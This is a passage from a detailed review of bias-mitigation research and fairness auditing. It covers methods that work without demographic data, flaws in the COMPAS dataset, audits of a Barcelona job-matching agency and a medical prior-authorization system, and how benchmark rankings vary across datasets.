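$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; \ell_i - \eta)^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error for person $i$. The formula ignores errors below the threshold and squares the excess above it. Suppose one model has an error of 0.1 for 90 people and 0.9 for the other 10, while another has errors of 0.2 and 0.4. Ordinary training prefers the first model because its average error is 0.18 rather than 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the formula gives 0.036 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so it strongly prefers the model that is better for the 10 people.

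The full method guarantees an upper limit on the average error of every group of at least a chosen minimum size, but this limit can be much higher than the actual error. A group with low average error may include a few people with large errors, and training may then focus on them instead of on a group with high average error.

The team tested the method on simulated data and on an autocomplete system for tweets. They recruited people online to use the system to retype tweets written in African-American English or Standard American English, then simulated how the mix of users would change over time. Median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority.

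These results don't carry over to lending. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination. The method may also prioritize people whose records are wrong, since bad data also produces large errors.

Lahoti and colleagues proposed a variant in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). They train a second model to find regions of the data where the first does badly, and then train the first to do better there. Scattered mistakes in the data should mislead this method less, because they don't form a region that the second model can find.

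Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* that such regions may be unrelated to the protected attribute of interest. A developer concerned about bias by sex might end up with groups that differ by race. Zhao and colleagues propose choosing columns known to be related to the attribute, such as age as a stand-in for race in US prison data, and training the model so that its predictions don't correlate with those columns.

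According to their theory, if a column has a correlation of $\rho$ with the attribute, and training removes all correlation between that column and the predictions, the predictions can still have a correlation of up to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with the attribute. Even when $\rho$ is 0.8, which is high for real data about people, the remaining correlation can be as high as 0.6. Without recorded attributes, the developer can't check how much correlation remains.

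### Privacy, consent and imposed categories

Besides overriding people's choice not to disclose their race, guessing can raise legal problems. Imana and colleagues note that where the GDPR applies, guessed attributes may count as personal data that require consent. Guesses made to help people can also be misused. Researchers developed BISG to estimate racial disparities in health care across whole populations, but it later helped identify individual car borrowers who might qualify for settlement payments. Someone could use the same data to exclude those borrowers.

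Defenders reply that some techniques, such as calculating a range, avoid labelling individuals. Estimating group totals usually involves guessing individuals' attributes at an intermediate step, but *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* shows that the totals can be accurate when those guesses are poor. With one of its methods, the guesses were sometimes worse than random even though the estimated shares were close to the truth. Poor guesses make a method less tempting to misuse for labelling individuals, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee privacy. SLD, the method it recommends, improved the individual guesses somewhat.

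Imposed categories are harder to deal with. Guessing sex from only two options misclassifies anyone who fits neither, and being assigned a gender by someone else can cause psychological harm. Guessing also relies on stereotypes, in the sense that it treats a group's typical traits as evidence of membership. Estimating group totals avoids labeling individuals, but the auditor still decides which groups exist. Self-reported attributes impose less, although people can only choose from the options on the form.

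Supporters of these techniques can fairly point out that leaving a dataset out also harms people. Members of a group that a lender discriminates against may care more about being refused a loan than about an imprecise estimate that isn't linked to their names. But this argument depends on the estimate being good enough to reveal the discrimination, and the evidence for that is also incomplete.

### Tests on datasets with known groups

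Researchers usually test these techniques on datasets that record the attribute, with that column hidden.

| Technique | Test data | Source of the true groups |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from addresses (Chen and colleagues) | US mortgage applications | Applicants' own reports |
| Guessing for advertising audits (Imana and colleagues) | Simulated ads, North Carolina voters | Voter records |
| Estimating group totals (*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*) | Adult, COMPAS, credit cards | Hidden column |
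| Calculating a range (Ramineni and colleagues) | Simulated populations, Adult, COMPAS, German Credit | Simulation or hidden column |
| Training without labels (Hashimoto and colleagues) | Simulated data, tweets | Simulation or estimates |

Every real dataset in the table except the tweets needed recorded attributes to be used. The techniques are meant to remove that requirement, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the same few datasets that their supporters consider too narrow. The tweets are an exception only because the researchers estimated the groups, so that test also depends on guesses. In the German Credit test, Ramineni and colleagues compared their estimates with the "true" gap between men and women, although the file doesn't reliably show which people are women.

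A guesser's error rates can change from one population to another. Suppose an auditor finds that a guesser correctly classifies 85 percent of mortgage applicants in each group, then uses it on car loans, where the measured gap is 0.14. Correcting for 85 percent accuracy gives a gap of 0.20. If the guesser correctly classifies only 75 percent of car borrowers in each group, the true gap is 0.28, and the auditor could not detect the mistake from the car loan file.

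Researchers can simulate some of these differences, as the tests with altered group shares did, but only the kinds they think of. A more direct check is to collect the attribute for a random sample of the people being studied. An American car lender could do this through a voluntary self-test, compare the answers with its guesses, and apply the measured error rates to the rest of its customers. A low response rate would make the check less reliable, and the results might not apply to other lenders' borrowers.

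## The case for judging each system in its own setting

All the approaches described so far try to measure gaps between groups in datasets, whether the groups are recorded or estimated. Some researchers doubt that this reveals much about fairness in practice, however many datasets a study includes. They argue that harm depends on what an institution does with a prediction and on the people it affects, and that a public dataset leaves most of this out. So they would study each system where people use it, and they don't accept good benchmark results as evidence that a deployed system is fair.

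### What the COMPAS data measure

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about criminal justice, using as its main example COMPAS, the Florida dataset that ProPublica compiled. The dataset records each defendant's race, sex, age, criminal history, current charge, risk score from 1 to 10, and any rearrest over the next two years.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) recounts ProPublica's best-known finding, which concerned the tool's errors. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black people and 23 percent of white people as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28 percent of Black people and 48 percent of white people as lower risk.

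Bao and colleagues point out that COMPAS is a pretrial dataset, so the decision is whether to hold someone before trial. American courts accept few reasons for doing so, mainly the risk that the person will flee or commit a violent crime. Rearrest within two years is a different outcome. Many cases close well before then, so an arrest for a non-violent crime a year after the case ended can count as recidivism.

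Other pretrial datasets record missed court dates, which researchers often treat as flight. But people also miss court because of work, transport or scheduling problems, which are more common among poorer defendants. A model trained on this outcome may label these defendants a flight risk when a text message reminder would have been enough to get them to court.

The recorded race labels have problems too. COMPAS has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, and it treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity. Bao and colleagues also cite a study of other criminal justice data in which the race labels officers assigned were inconsistent for everyone except people they had labelled Black.

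Finally, the follow-up periods differ between people with and without a rearrest, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces to a processing mistake. When ProPublica had less than two years of data on someone, it kept them if they had been rearrested and dropped them if they hadn't. Suppose 45 of 100 defendants with two years of follow-up are rearrested, and 30 of 100 with only one year. ProPublica would keep all of the first group but only the 30 rearrested people from the second, so the rearrest rate would be 75 out of 130, or 58 percent, instead of 45 percent.

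### From a fairer score to a fairer decision

Even with perfect data, a mitigation method changes only the score, and other people decide how to use it. Local authorities choose which scores count as high risk. One study that Bao and colleagues cite found that the chance of rearrest for "high risk" defendants ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the tool. In Kentucky, some low-risk defendants are released automatically, but most places let the judge decide.

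Suppose a method makes the tool flag 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants as high risk, so the demographic parity difference is zero. Judges detain everyone the tool flags, plus ten Black defendants and two white defendants it recommended for release. Detention rates are then 40 and 32 percent, a gap that a benchmark comparison would not show. Some studies suggest that judges depart from recommendations more often for Black defendants, but it isn't yet clear whether this widens or narrows the gap in detention.

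Researchers unfamiliar with the courts can also misjudge which outcomes favour the defendant. One member of Bao's team had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the favourable result because the dataset coded it as positive. Other papers treat being granted bail as good for the defendant, though many people can't afford it and stay in jail.

The team focuses its criticism on pretrial decisions but extends it to other uses, such as sentencing and parole, where the data have similar problems. For example, parole officers watch some people more closely than others, and someone sent back to prison for breaking a parole rule has no chance to be rearrested. Using a tool that predicts crime also favours locking people up to prevent it, whereas a judge passing sentence may care about rehabilitation, and more equal error rates don't settle which aim should come first.

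Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a generic test of new methods. They accept some research on criminal justice data, but they want researchers to work with people who know how courts use these tools. For a purely technical test, they prefer a well-designed simulation.

### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) is an example of auditing a system in its own setting. It examined Barcelona Activa, a city agency that uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform, to find candidates for employers. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. They include sex (with a non-binary or other category), age and country of origin, as well as education, sector, salary and contract type. Sex is missing from 24 percent of records and country of origin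 from 14.5 percent.

The audit followed candidates through seven stages and noted what the agency could not see at each.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sets the requirements, hours and pay | A procedure for checking the requirements for bias |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes on the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | A record of the terms |
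| 4. Search | TalentClue filters and ranks profiles | The ranking rules, and a record of the filters used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns matching profiles | A record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses candidates | Reasons for the choices |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on the results |

Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell found a different pattern in the shortlists when she separated the types of job. Auditors who looked only at the overall figures would have found the system fair to women.

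| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in the better-paid and full-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, they were 27 percent of matched candidates but under 15 percent of those shortlisted. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of the 20 sectors, so the gap wasn't only due to men and women working in different fields.

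Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3 percent of men and 10.4 percent of women. The data included nobody over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. Analysts shortlisted 10.3 percent of Spanish candidates, compared with 5.8 percent of other EU citizens and 6.5 percent of people from outside the EU.

### What a benchmark would have missed

Galdón-Clavell compares the full audit with one that checks only overall hiring rates, but much of the comparison also applies to benchmarks. If researchers turned the agency's records into a benchmark dataset, it would easily pass the attribute filter. If they then chose hiring as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute, they would see almost no gap. They could find the gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs only if they kept those columns and split the data by them.

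Measuring a gap between two groups requires people from both, so it could not have revealed that older workers were missing. Galdón-Clavell noticed their absence by comparing the candidates with a labour force survey. The cause is unknown. Older people may not register, searches may exclude them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

A mitigation method that did well on this dataset might not help the agency either. Barcelona Activa can't retrain TalentClue, and a fairer ranking wouldn't change the employers' requirements or the analysts' search terms.

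The audit has serious gaps of its own. It has no data on candidates' skills or experience, so it can't show whether analysts passed over women who were as well qualified as the men they chose. It also can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. The reassuring figure on hiring is based on results that the agency doesn't collect systematically.

Some of the results for smaller groups are also doubtful. Galdón-Clavell calls the results on origin and on non-binary candidates indicative only. The audit lists 242 people in the non-EU group and reports that 0.077 percent of them were forwarded to employers. That is less than one person, so the two figures may count different things. Analysts shortlisted 3.5 percent of non-binary candidates, against 11.9 percent of men, but the non-binary group had only 285 people, so 3.5 percent is about ten. The results for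 women rest on far more data.

### A medical authorization system

Anterior took a very different approach in its March 2026 evaluation of its own product. The company sells software that helps American health insurers with prior authorization, the process of deciding whether to cover a treatment before a patient receives it. The software reads the patient's clinical documents and either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer, so it never recommends refusal.

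Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, argue against comparing approval rates, because medical needs and guidelines legitimately differ by age and sex. They instead measured how often the software's results differed from trained nurses' judgments, using 7,166 cases under 27 sets of guidelines. They decided in advance to call a difference between groups negligible only if its 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely within five percentage points of zero.

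The researchers took patients' attributes only from the clinical documents and did not guess race or sex when it was missing. They used insurance type as a stand-in for socioeconomic status.

| Attribute | Missing | Error rates | 95% range for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 9% | Women 5.8%, men 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Age | 2% | 22 to 50: 5.8%, 51 and over: 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
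| Socioeconomic status | 65% | Low 5.9%, high 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Race | 87% | Non-white 6.7%, white 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The results for sex and age are fairly convincing within the cases studied. For race, the study had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap. When the team accounted for the different guidelines, the range extended past five points, and they called the result inconclusive. They also had to combine everyone who wasn't white into one group of 164 people.

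A margin of five percentage points is generous when the overall error rate is about 6 percent. In a large enough study, error rates of 4 percent for one group and 8 percent for another could still count as a negligible difference. The measure also combines two kinds of error with different effects. If all of one group's errors were unnecessary reviews and all of another's were mistaken approvals, their error rates could match even though only the first group faced extra delays. If the nurses were biased, software that copied their decisions would also look fair.

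The two audits show that the choice of measure depends on the setting. Barcelona has no trusted list of who deserved to be shortlisted, so Galdón-Clavell could not calculate error rates as Anterior did. Anterior could compare results with nurses' decisions, but equal approval rates would have been a poor goal. These differences also make it impossible to say which system is fairer.

### Why developers still want general evidence

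Supporters of benchmarks can reply that audits like these are too slow and scarce to guide most decisions. The Barcelona data end in 2022, but the audit appeared in 2026. Over the five years it covers, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, so even a good audit may describe a system that has since changed. The audit's funding terms also limited it to bias, so it did not examine privacy or governance. In criminal justice, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may need years to get access to data, and that agreements with agencies often restrict what researchers can share.

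Confidentiality is a problem even when an audit is complete. TalentClue's ranking rules remained secret from both the auditor and the agency, and Anterior published only summary figures about the guidelines. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5 percent had posted one. Of the posted audits, 96 percent reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

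Researchers also need some way to tell whether a new method improves on an old one. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but uses COMPAS because the earlier method it builds on was tested on the same data. It describes the result as a technical comparison only. This seems a reasonable use of a flawed dataset, though Bao and colleagues would say it also helps keep COMPAS in use. They note that reviewers may reject a paper that omits a familiar benchmark, so each study that uses one gives the next study a reason to do the same.

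A developer building a hiring tool has to choose a mitigation method, or decide to do without one, before employers start using the tool and there are real decisions to audit. Benchmark results can at least help rule out methods that often fail, and an audit can then check the chosen method in use.

### BiMi Sheets

BiMi Sheets, a documentation format from May 2025, could help connect the two kinds of evidence. Each sheet describes one version of a bias mitigation method in a page or two, including how it works, which fairness measures it supports, what kind of model and data it needs, and which use cases it has been tested on.

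These details can rule out a method before anyone runs an experiment. For example, Fairlearn's Threshold Optimizer, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, needs a model that produces scores, according to its sheet. Anterior's software gives only a yes-or-no recommendation, so the method would have no scores to apply cut-offs to, however well it performed on Adult.

The list of tested use cases helps a developer see how much they differ from the planned use. Of the 24 example sheets, 13 list Adult, and seven of those list no other dataset for that version of the software. Four sheets cover ways to reorder search results, from a paper about LinkedIn's tool for finding job candidates. They might interest an agency like Barcelona Activa, but the only use case they list is synthetic data. According to the sheets, the original paper also used a private dataset, which outsiders can't check.

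A list of use cases doesn't show how well a method worked. One sheet includes a warning that its method didn't seem to make predictions on the Adult dataset any fairer, but most sheets give no results. The format would be more useful if organisations added what happened when they used a method on real applicants or patients. The Barcelona audit and Anterior's evaluation couldn't provide these results because neither tested a mitigation method.

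## Whether conclusions change with the choice of datasets

A developer choosing a mitigation method before launch can use a benchmark comparison only if its results hold on other data. A method might narrow the gap between groups by 0.15 on one dataset and 0.02 on another, or narrow it on one and widen it on the other. Or every method might narrow the gap on every dataset, but a different one might work best on each. The ranking from one dataset would then be a poor guide to the ranking on another, but a developer who only wants a method that works could still use the comparison.

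### The FairGround experiment

The broadest evidence comes from Simson and colleagues, who trained 5,440 models on FairGround's 136 scenarios. For each scenario, they trained a plain logistic regression as the baseline and applied seven mitigation methods, repeating each five times with different random splits into training and test data. Two of the methods alter the data before training, four change the training, and one adjusts the predictions afterwards.

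The team subtracted the plain model's score from each mitigated model's score on the same scenario and split. If the plain model had a gap of 0.12 and the mitigated one 0.09, the change was −0.03. Methods can then be compared across datasets that start with very different gaps.

Many of the changes were 0.01 or less in either direction, and the team counts the method as ineffective in these cases, though some of them may have had little gap to close. Larger improvements in fairness often came with a loss of accuracy.

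No method consistently ranked first. Three tended to rank well, though their positions varied considerably between scenarios: Learning Fair Representations, which re-encodes people's data to hide their group; Grid Search Reduction, which trains many models and selects one with a good compromise between accuracy and fairness; and Adversarial Debiasing, which trains the model against a second one that predicts the group. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and Adversarial Debiasing often reduced accuracy a lot.

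To find out why results varied, the team trained a separate model to predict each method's effect from a scenario's characteristics. How well the other columns predicted the protected attribute was important for all seven methods. This makes sense because a model without a sex column can still treat men and women differently if other columns give the same information. Differences between groups in the rate of good outcomes mattered greatly for some methods and very little for others.

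Adversarial Debiasing depended more on the share of yes-or-no and whole-number columns, a result that is harder to interpret. The 136 scenarios come from only 22 sources, so the predictions may have relied partly on features that identify the source. The ten Folktables entries, for example, are alike in many ways. These results are useful clues to what makes a method succeed, but they don't establish a cause.

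### Which methods ever come first

Simson and colleagues also checked whether each method ever came first on several smaller collections of datasets that other researchers use. These include the usual trio of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a collection matching a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, and one matching ABCFair, a software library for comparing fairness methods. The results below are the same for the demographic parity difference and the team's version of the equalized odds difference, which counts only true positives.

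| Method | Usual three datasets | Friedler's five | ABCFair's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate Impact Remover | Never first | First at least once | First at least once |
| Learning Fair Representations | First at least once | First at least once | Never first |
| Grid Search Reduction | First at least once | First at least once | First at least once |
| Adversarial Debiasing | First at least once | First at least once | First at least once |
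| Meta-Algorithm | First at least once | First at least once | First at least once |
| GerryFair | Never first | Never first | First at least once |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | Never first | Never first | First at least once |

(The paper's main text lists group-specific thresholds in place of the last method, so it isn't clear which of the two the team ran.)

A researcher who used only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit would never see three of the seven methods win. It's tempting to read this as proof that datasets change conclusions, but most of it could be a matter of numbers. Suppose all seven methods were equally good and luck decided the winner on each dataset. On three datasets, the expected number of methods that never win is

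$$7 \times \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{3} \approx 4.4.$$

Even if the datasets don't differ in any way that affects the methods, the chance that a given method wins on none of 44 datasets is about 0.01, so almost every method will win somewhere in a large collection. Each method may have had more than 44 chances to win by luck, because four methods came first on the usual three datasets. That could happen if the team counted each random split separately.

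Friedler's and ABCFair's collections make a better comparison because each has five datasets. Learning Fair Representations wins in one collection and never in the other. But under the same assumption of pure luck, a method has a 46 percent chance of not winning on any of five datasets. The table is good evidence that a small collection can mislead, but it only weakly indicates whether the cause is the particular datasets or their small number.

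FairGround's own small collections can't show how much results typically disagree between scenarios, because the team chose scenarios whose results disagree. Its algorithm starts with the scenario whose results correlate least with all the others, then keeps adding the one that correlates least with those already chosen. In the larger collection, it stops when no remaining candidate has a negative average correlation. This is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but a typical figure would need an average over all pairs of scenarios from different sources. The algorithm's first step already calculates each scenario's average correlation with all the others, so most of the calculation is already done.

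The 22 scenarios in the larger of these collections come from only 12 sources. They include three COMPAS files, three versions of German Credit, and the Folktables task on public health insurance twice, once in full and once as a smaller sample, both times with race as the attribute. The rule concerns the average correlation with the whole collection, so two versions of one dataset don't have to give different results from each other. Still, because the collection includes such versions, some of the variation between "datasets" may come from how the data were prepared.

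### One dataset prepared seven ways

Simson, Fabris and Kern tested that possibility on Bank Marketing, a Portuguese bank's record of sales calls. The nine articles they compared used the data in seven different ways. The articles differed in their protected attributes, and those that used age divided it into two groups at different cutoffs. They also used two versions of the file, one of which had extra columns and slightly fewer calls.

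The researchers trained the same 13 models under each of the seven preparations, averaged each model's scores over ten random splits, and ranked the models. Twelve were default settings of an automated machine learning library, and the other was a logistic regression. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of preparations. This rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

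The average correlation between preparations was 0.747 for predictive performance, measured by the F1 score, but only 0.04 for the gap in true positive rates. Someone who chose a model for its predictive performance would have made a similar choice whichever article's preparation they copied, but a model's fairness under one preparation was almost no guide to its fairness under another. In one run, the second-best model for fairness under one preparation was the second-worst under another.

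The fairness rankings were less stable partly because the models' fairness gaps differed by only 0.10 on average within a preparation, compared with 0.20 for their F1 scores, so a small disturbance could reorder them more easily. The true positive rate is also measured on fewer people, because it uses only the clients who accepted the bank's offer. The researchers give this as the likely reason that rankings by demographic parity difference, which uses everyone, were more stable.

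These 13 were ordinary models, not mitigation methods. The researchers repeated the analysis with the algorithms from the 2019 comparison, most of which were fairness-aware. They measured fairness by disparate impact and again found that the rankings were unstable.

The experiment isolates the effect of data preparation because every ranking comes from the same bank's phone calls. Preparation is therefore a serious alternative explanation when two papers reach different conclusions on different datasets. If one team uses Adult and another uses COMPAS, they have probably also cleaned the data differently, and this evidence suggests that cleaning alone could reorder the results.

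The figure of 0.04 exaggerates the effect of cleaning, though, because the protected attribute changes too. A model that is fair between age groups may well be unfair between married and single clients, since these are separate questions. A stricter test would keep the file and the attribute fixed and vary only details of the preparation, such as where to divide the ages. It would also rank the models twice under one preparation with different random splits, to measure how much of the disagreement is noise.

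### A threshold method in eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) tests a single method across datasets rather than comparing several methods. The method is Fairlearn's Threshold Optimizer, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. The study covers eight evaluations with two or three models each, for 21 combinations in all. Two evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. The table gives the demographic parity difference before and after Narla applied the method.

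| Source | Groups compared | Gap before | Gap after | Models whose gap fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.545 to 0.857 | 0.571 to 0.714 | 1 of 3 |
| Law school students (two evaluations) | Race | 0.329 to 0.351 | 0.010 to 0.030 | 5 of 5 |
| Folktables income data | Race | 0.290 to 0.302 | 0.193 to 0.373 | 1 of 3 |
| Portuguese students, mathematics | Sex | 0.212 to 0.237 | 0.010 to 0.363 | 2 of 3 |
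| US health spending survey | Race | 0.069 to 0.092 | 0.013 to 0.253 | 2 of 3 |
| Lending Club consumer loans | Income band | 0.018 to 0.024 | 0.018 to 0.019 | 1 of 2 |
| US farm business loans | Type of business | 0.005 to 0.009 | 0.016 to 0.031 | 0 of 2 |

Narla's main finding is that the method's effect depends on the initial gap. The method reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05. Counting the law school data only once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept.

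#### The five exceptions

Four of the five cases in which a large gap grew come from COMPAS and Folktables, and very small groups explain them. The demographic parity difference compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, whatever their size. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a group of one can only have a rate of 0 or 100 percent. The COMPAS gaps of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 equal six, five and four sevenths, as one would expect if they were gaps between these two groups.

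When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap fell for all six COMPAS and Folktables models. With logistic regression, it fell from 0.385 to 0.187 on COMPAS and from 0.301 to 0.114 on Folktables. Overall, the number of models for which the gap fell rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The excluded groups made up only 8 of 1,235 test records in COMPAS, but including them had made a method that narrowed the gaps between larger groups look harmful. Without them, however, the audit no longer covers Native American defendants.

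In the fifth exception, a random forest on the student data, the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had chosen the cut-offs using the same records that trained the forest. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training records for choosing the cut-offs, the gap fell to 0.007 instead. The same change reversed a similar failure in the health spending data.

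The more defensible count is that the method works in 13 of 14 cases, which applies one rule throughout. Reporting 14 of 14 would be wrong because it would mean using one correction for some exceptions and a different one for another. Choosing the cut-offs on separate records also made the improvements smaller for the other two kinds of model on both the student and the health data.

#### The near-zero cases

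The evidence that the method does harm when the gap starts near zero is weaker than "3 of 4" suggests. One of the three increases was from 0.018 to 0.019. All four cases come from two loan datasets, and neither compares people by race or sex. The farm loan data compares types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, which isn't a protected attribute.

The choice of measure also affects the result. Before the intervention, one Lending Club model predicted default for under 4 percent of borrowers in every income group, so the gap between groups was below 4 percentage points. But it flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.778 times as often as the richest. After the intervention, the ratio was 0.973, close to equal, because the model now predicted default for about 40 percent of all borrowers, twice the real default rate. The intervention therefore removed a large disparity as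 measured by the ratio, but hardly any disparity had existed as measured by the difference. A lender that rejected everyone the new model flagged would turn away far more borrowers, both rich and poor.

Narla acknowledges that the Threshold Optimizer added a fairness constraint and also optimized for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correctly identifying people who default and people who repay. The original models used a standard cut-off, so some of the change would probably have happened without the fairness constraint.

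The near-zero results agree with what Biswas and Rajan found for their least biased models. This is some evidence that the small initial gap is responsible, but most of those models also predicted credit risk, so the cause could instead be something about loan data.

The two evaluations that used the law school data prepared it differently. One let the model see each student's race, and the other removed it. With the same kind of model, the gap fell from 0.351 to 0.030 in the first and from 0.342 to 0.014 in the second. The difference in preparation barely affected the conclusion, presumably because the gap shrank so much in both. Preparation is more likely to change the conclusion when methods or models are nearly tied, as in the Bank Marketing experiment.

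### Results that vary less

Some conclusions seem to hold across methods and datasets. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that eight mitigation methods all tended to narrow gaps on tabular data by lowering the rate of positive predictions for the advantaged group and raising it for the disadvantaged one. Earlier work on images and text found that methods often narrowed gaps by making results worse for both groups, so even this pattern may be limited to tabular data.

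The strength of the effect still varied. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions rose significantly in 37.5 to 84.4 percent of tasks. A developer could reasonably expect one group to gain and the other to lose, but could not predict by how much.

*FairSelect* (2026) suggests a reason for the variation. In its experiments, each method reduced disparities as expected on data designed to contain the kind of bias that method is meant to correct. The paper concludes that in real use the effect depends on the combination of method, model type, data and source of bias. If that's right, a developer learns less from a ranking averaged over many datasets than from knowing which kind of bias their own data has.

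### How many sources are enough

If a method's effect varies from one dataset to the next, the precision of its average effect depends on how many independent datasets a study has. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the effect between datasets and $N$ the number of datasets. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Suppose a method changes the gap by −0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between datasets. The standard error is 0.058 with three datasets, which is larger than the effect, and 0.018 with 30.

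The last column of the table gives the probability that the better of two methods comes out ahead in the study. This assumes that the better method leads by 0.02 on average and that its lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 between datasets.

| Independent sources | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Chance of ranking the two methods correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | ±0.25 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.032 | ±0.07 | 74% |
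| 19 | 0.023 | ±0.05 | 81% |
| 30 | 0.018 | ±0.04 | 86% |
| 68 | 0.012 | ±0.02 | 95% |

With three datasets, the study is only somewhat better than a coin toss at identifying the better method. With the 19 sources of real data in FairGround, it would be right about four times in five. If the true lead were 0.01, a study would need about 270 sources to be right 95 percent of the time. No collection that large exists in fairness research, but a developer loses little by choosing the worse of two methods that are this close.

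These figures count sources, not files or scenarios. If one treats FairGround's 136 scenarios as independent, the standard error is 0.009. If one counts only its 22 sources (including the synthetic ones), it is 0.021. The truth probably lies in between, because two tasks from one census survey do provide more information than one. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

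$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r},$$

where $n$ is the number of scenarios, $m$ the average number per source and $r$ the correlation between results from the same source. With 136 scenarios, about 6.2 per source and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 38. Nobody should rely on that correlation without measuring it, so counting each source once is the safer default.

Narla's results look more modest under the same rule. The 14 cases with large initial gaps come from four sources. After the correction for small groups, most models improved on each of the four. If the method were equally likely to help or harm on each source, that would happen one time in 16. The four cases with initial gaps near zero come from two sources, too few to support a rule about when to avoid the method.

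### Estimating how stable a ranking is

Researchers don't have to guess how much their rankings would change with other datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark from May 2026, shows how to estimate this from the datasets they already have. It concerns predictive performance, not fairness, and compares 445 combinations of data processing and model on 108 tables that contain text. The procedure is:

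1. Divide some or all of the tables at random into two equally large sets with none in common.
2. Rank the models separately on each set.
3. Count the pairs of models that the two rankings put in opposite orders.
4. Repeat with other random divisions and average the results.
5. Do the same with smaller sets, to see how agreement grows with the number of tables, and extend the curve to the full collection.

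The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

With 54 tables in each set, tau was about 0.86, so the two rankings disagreed on 7 percent of pairs. The researchers then estimated a tau of about 0.93 between the ranking on all 108 tables and the ranking from an unlimited supply of similar tables, which means 3.5 percent of pairs would be in the wrong order. This tau is higher than 0.86 because the first comparison includes the errors of two limited benchmarks.

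The estimate may be somewhat optimistic because the calculation treats the 108 tables as independent, although they come from 33 sources. If tables from one source end up in both sets, the rankings will tend to agree for that reason alone. A team that applied the method to FairGround should keep all the scenarios from a source in the same set, which would leave about 11 sources in each.

Finding the best model usually takes fewer datasets than getting the whole ranking right, because near-ties between lower-ranked models don't affect first place. But *STRABLE* shows that the second-best model isn't always the hardest to rule out as the best. A model that is far behind on average can still rank first on a small benchmark if its results vary widely between datasets. This could easily happen in fairness comparisons, where a method may do very well on some datasets and fail on others.

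The same paper tests whether a type of data changes the ranking. Its six tables about food gave a ranking that matched the overall one poorly, with a tau of 0.27. Any six tables will match less well than a larger set, so the researchers compared the food tables with 200 random sets of six. The tau for food fell below the range that contained 95 percent of these sets, so the subject probably did make a difference. Most other fields, such as commerce, stayed within the range for their size. Fairness researchers could test American or credit datasets in the same way, instead of assuming that a different ranking on five such datasets is due to the type of data.

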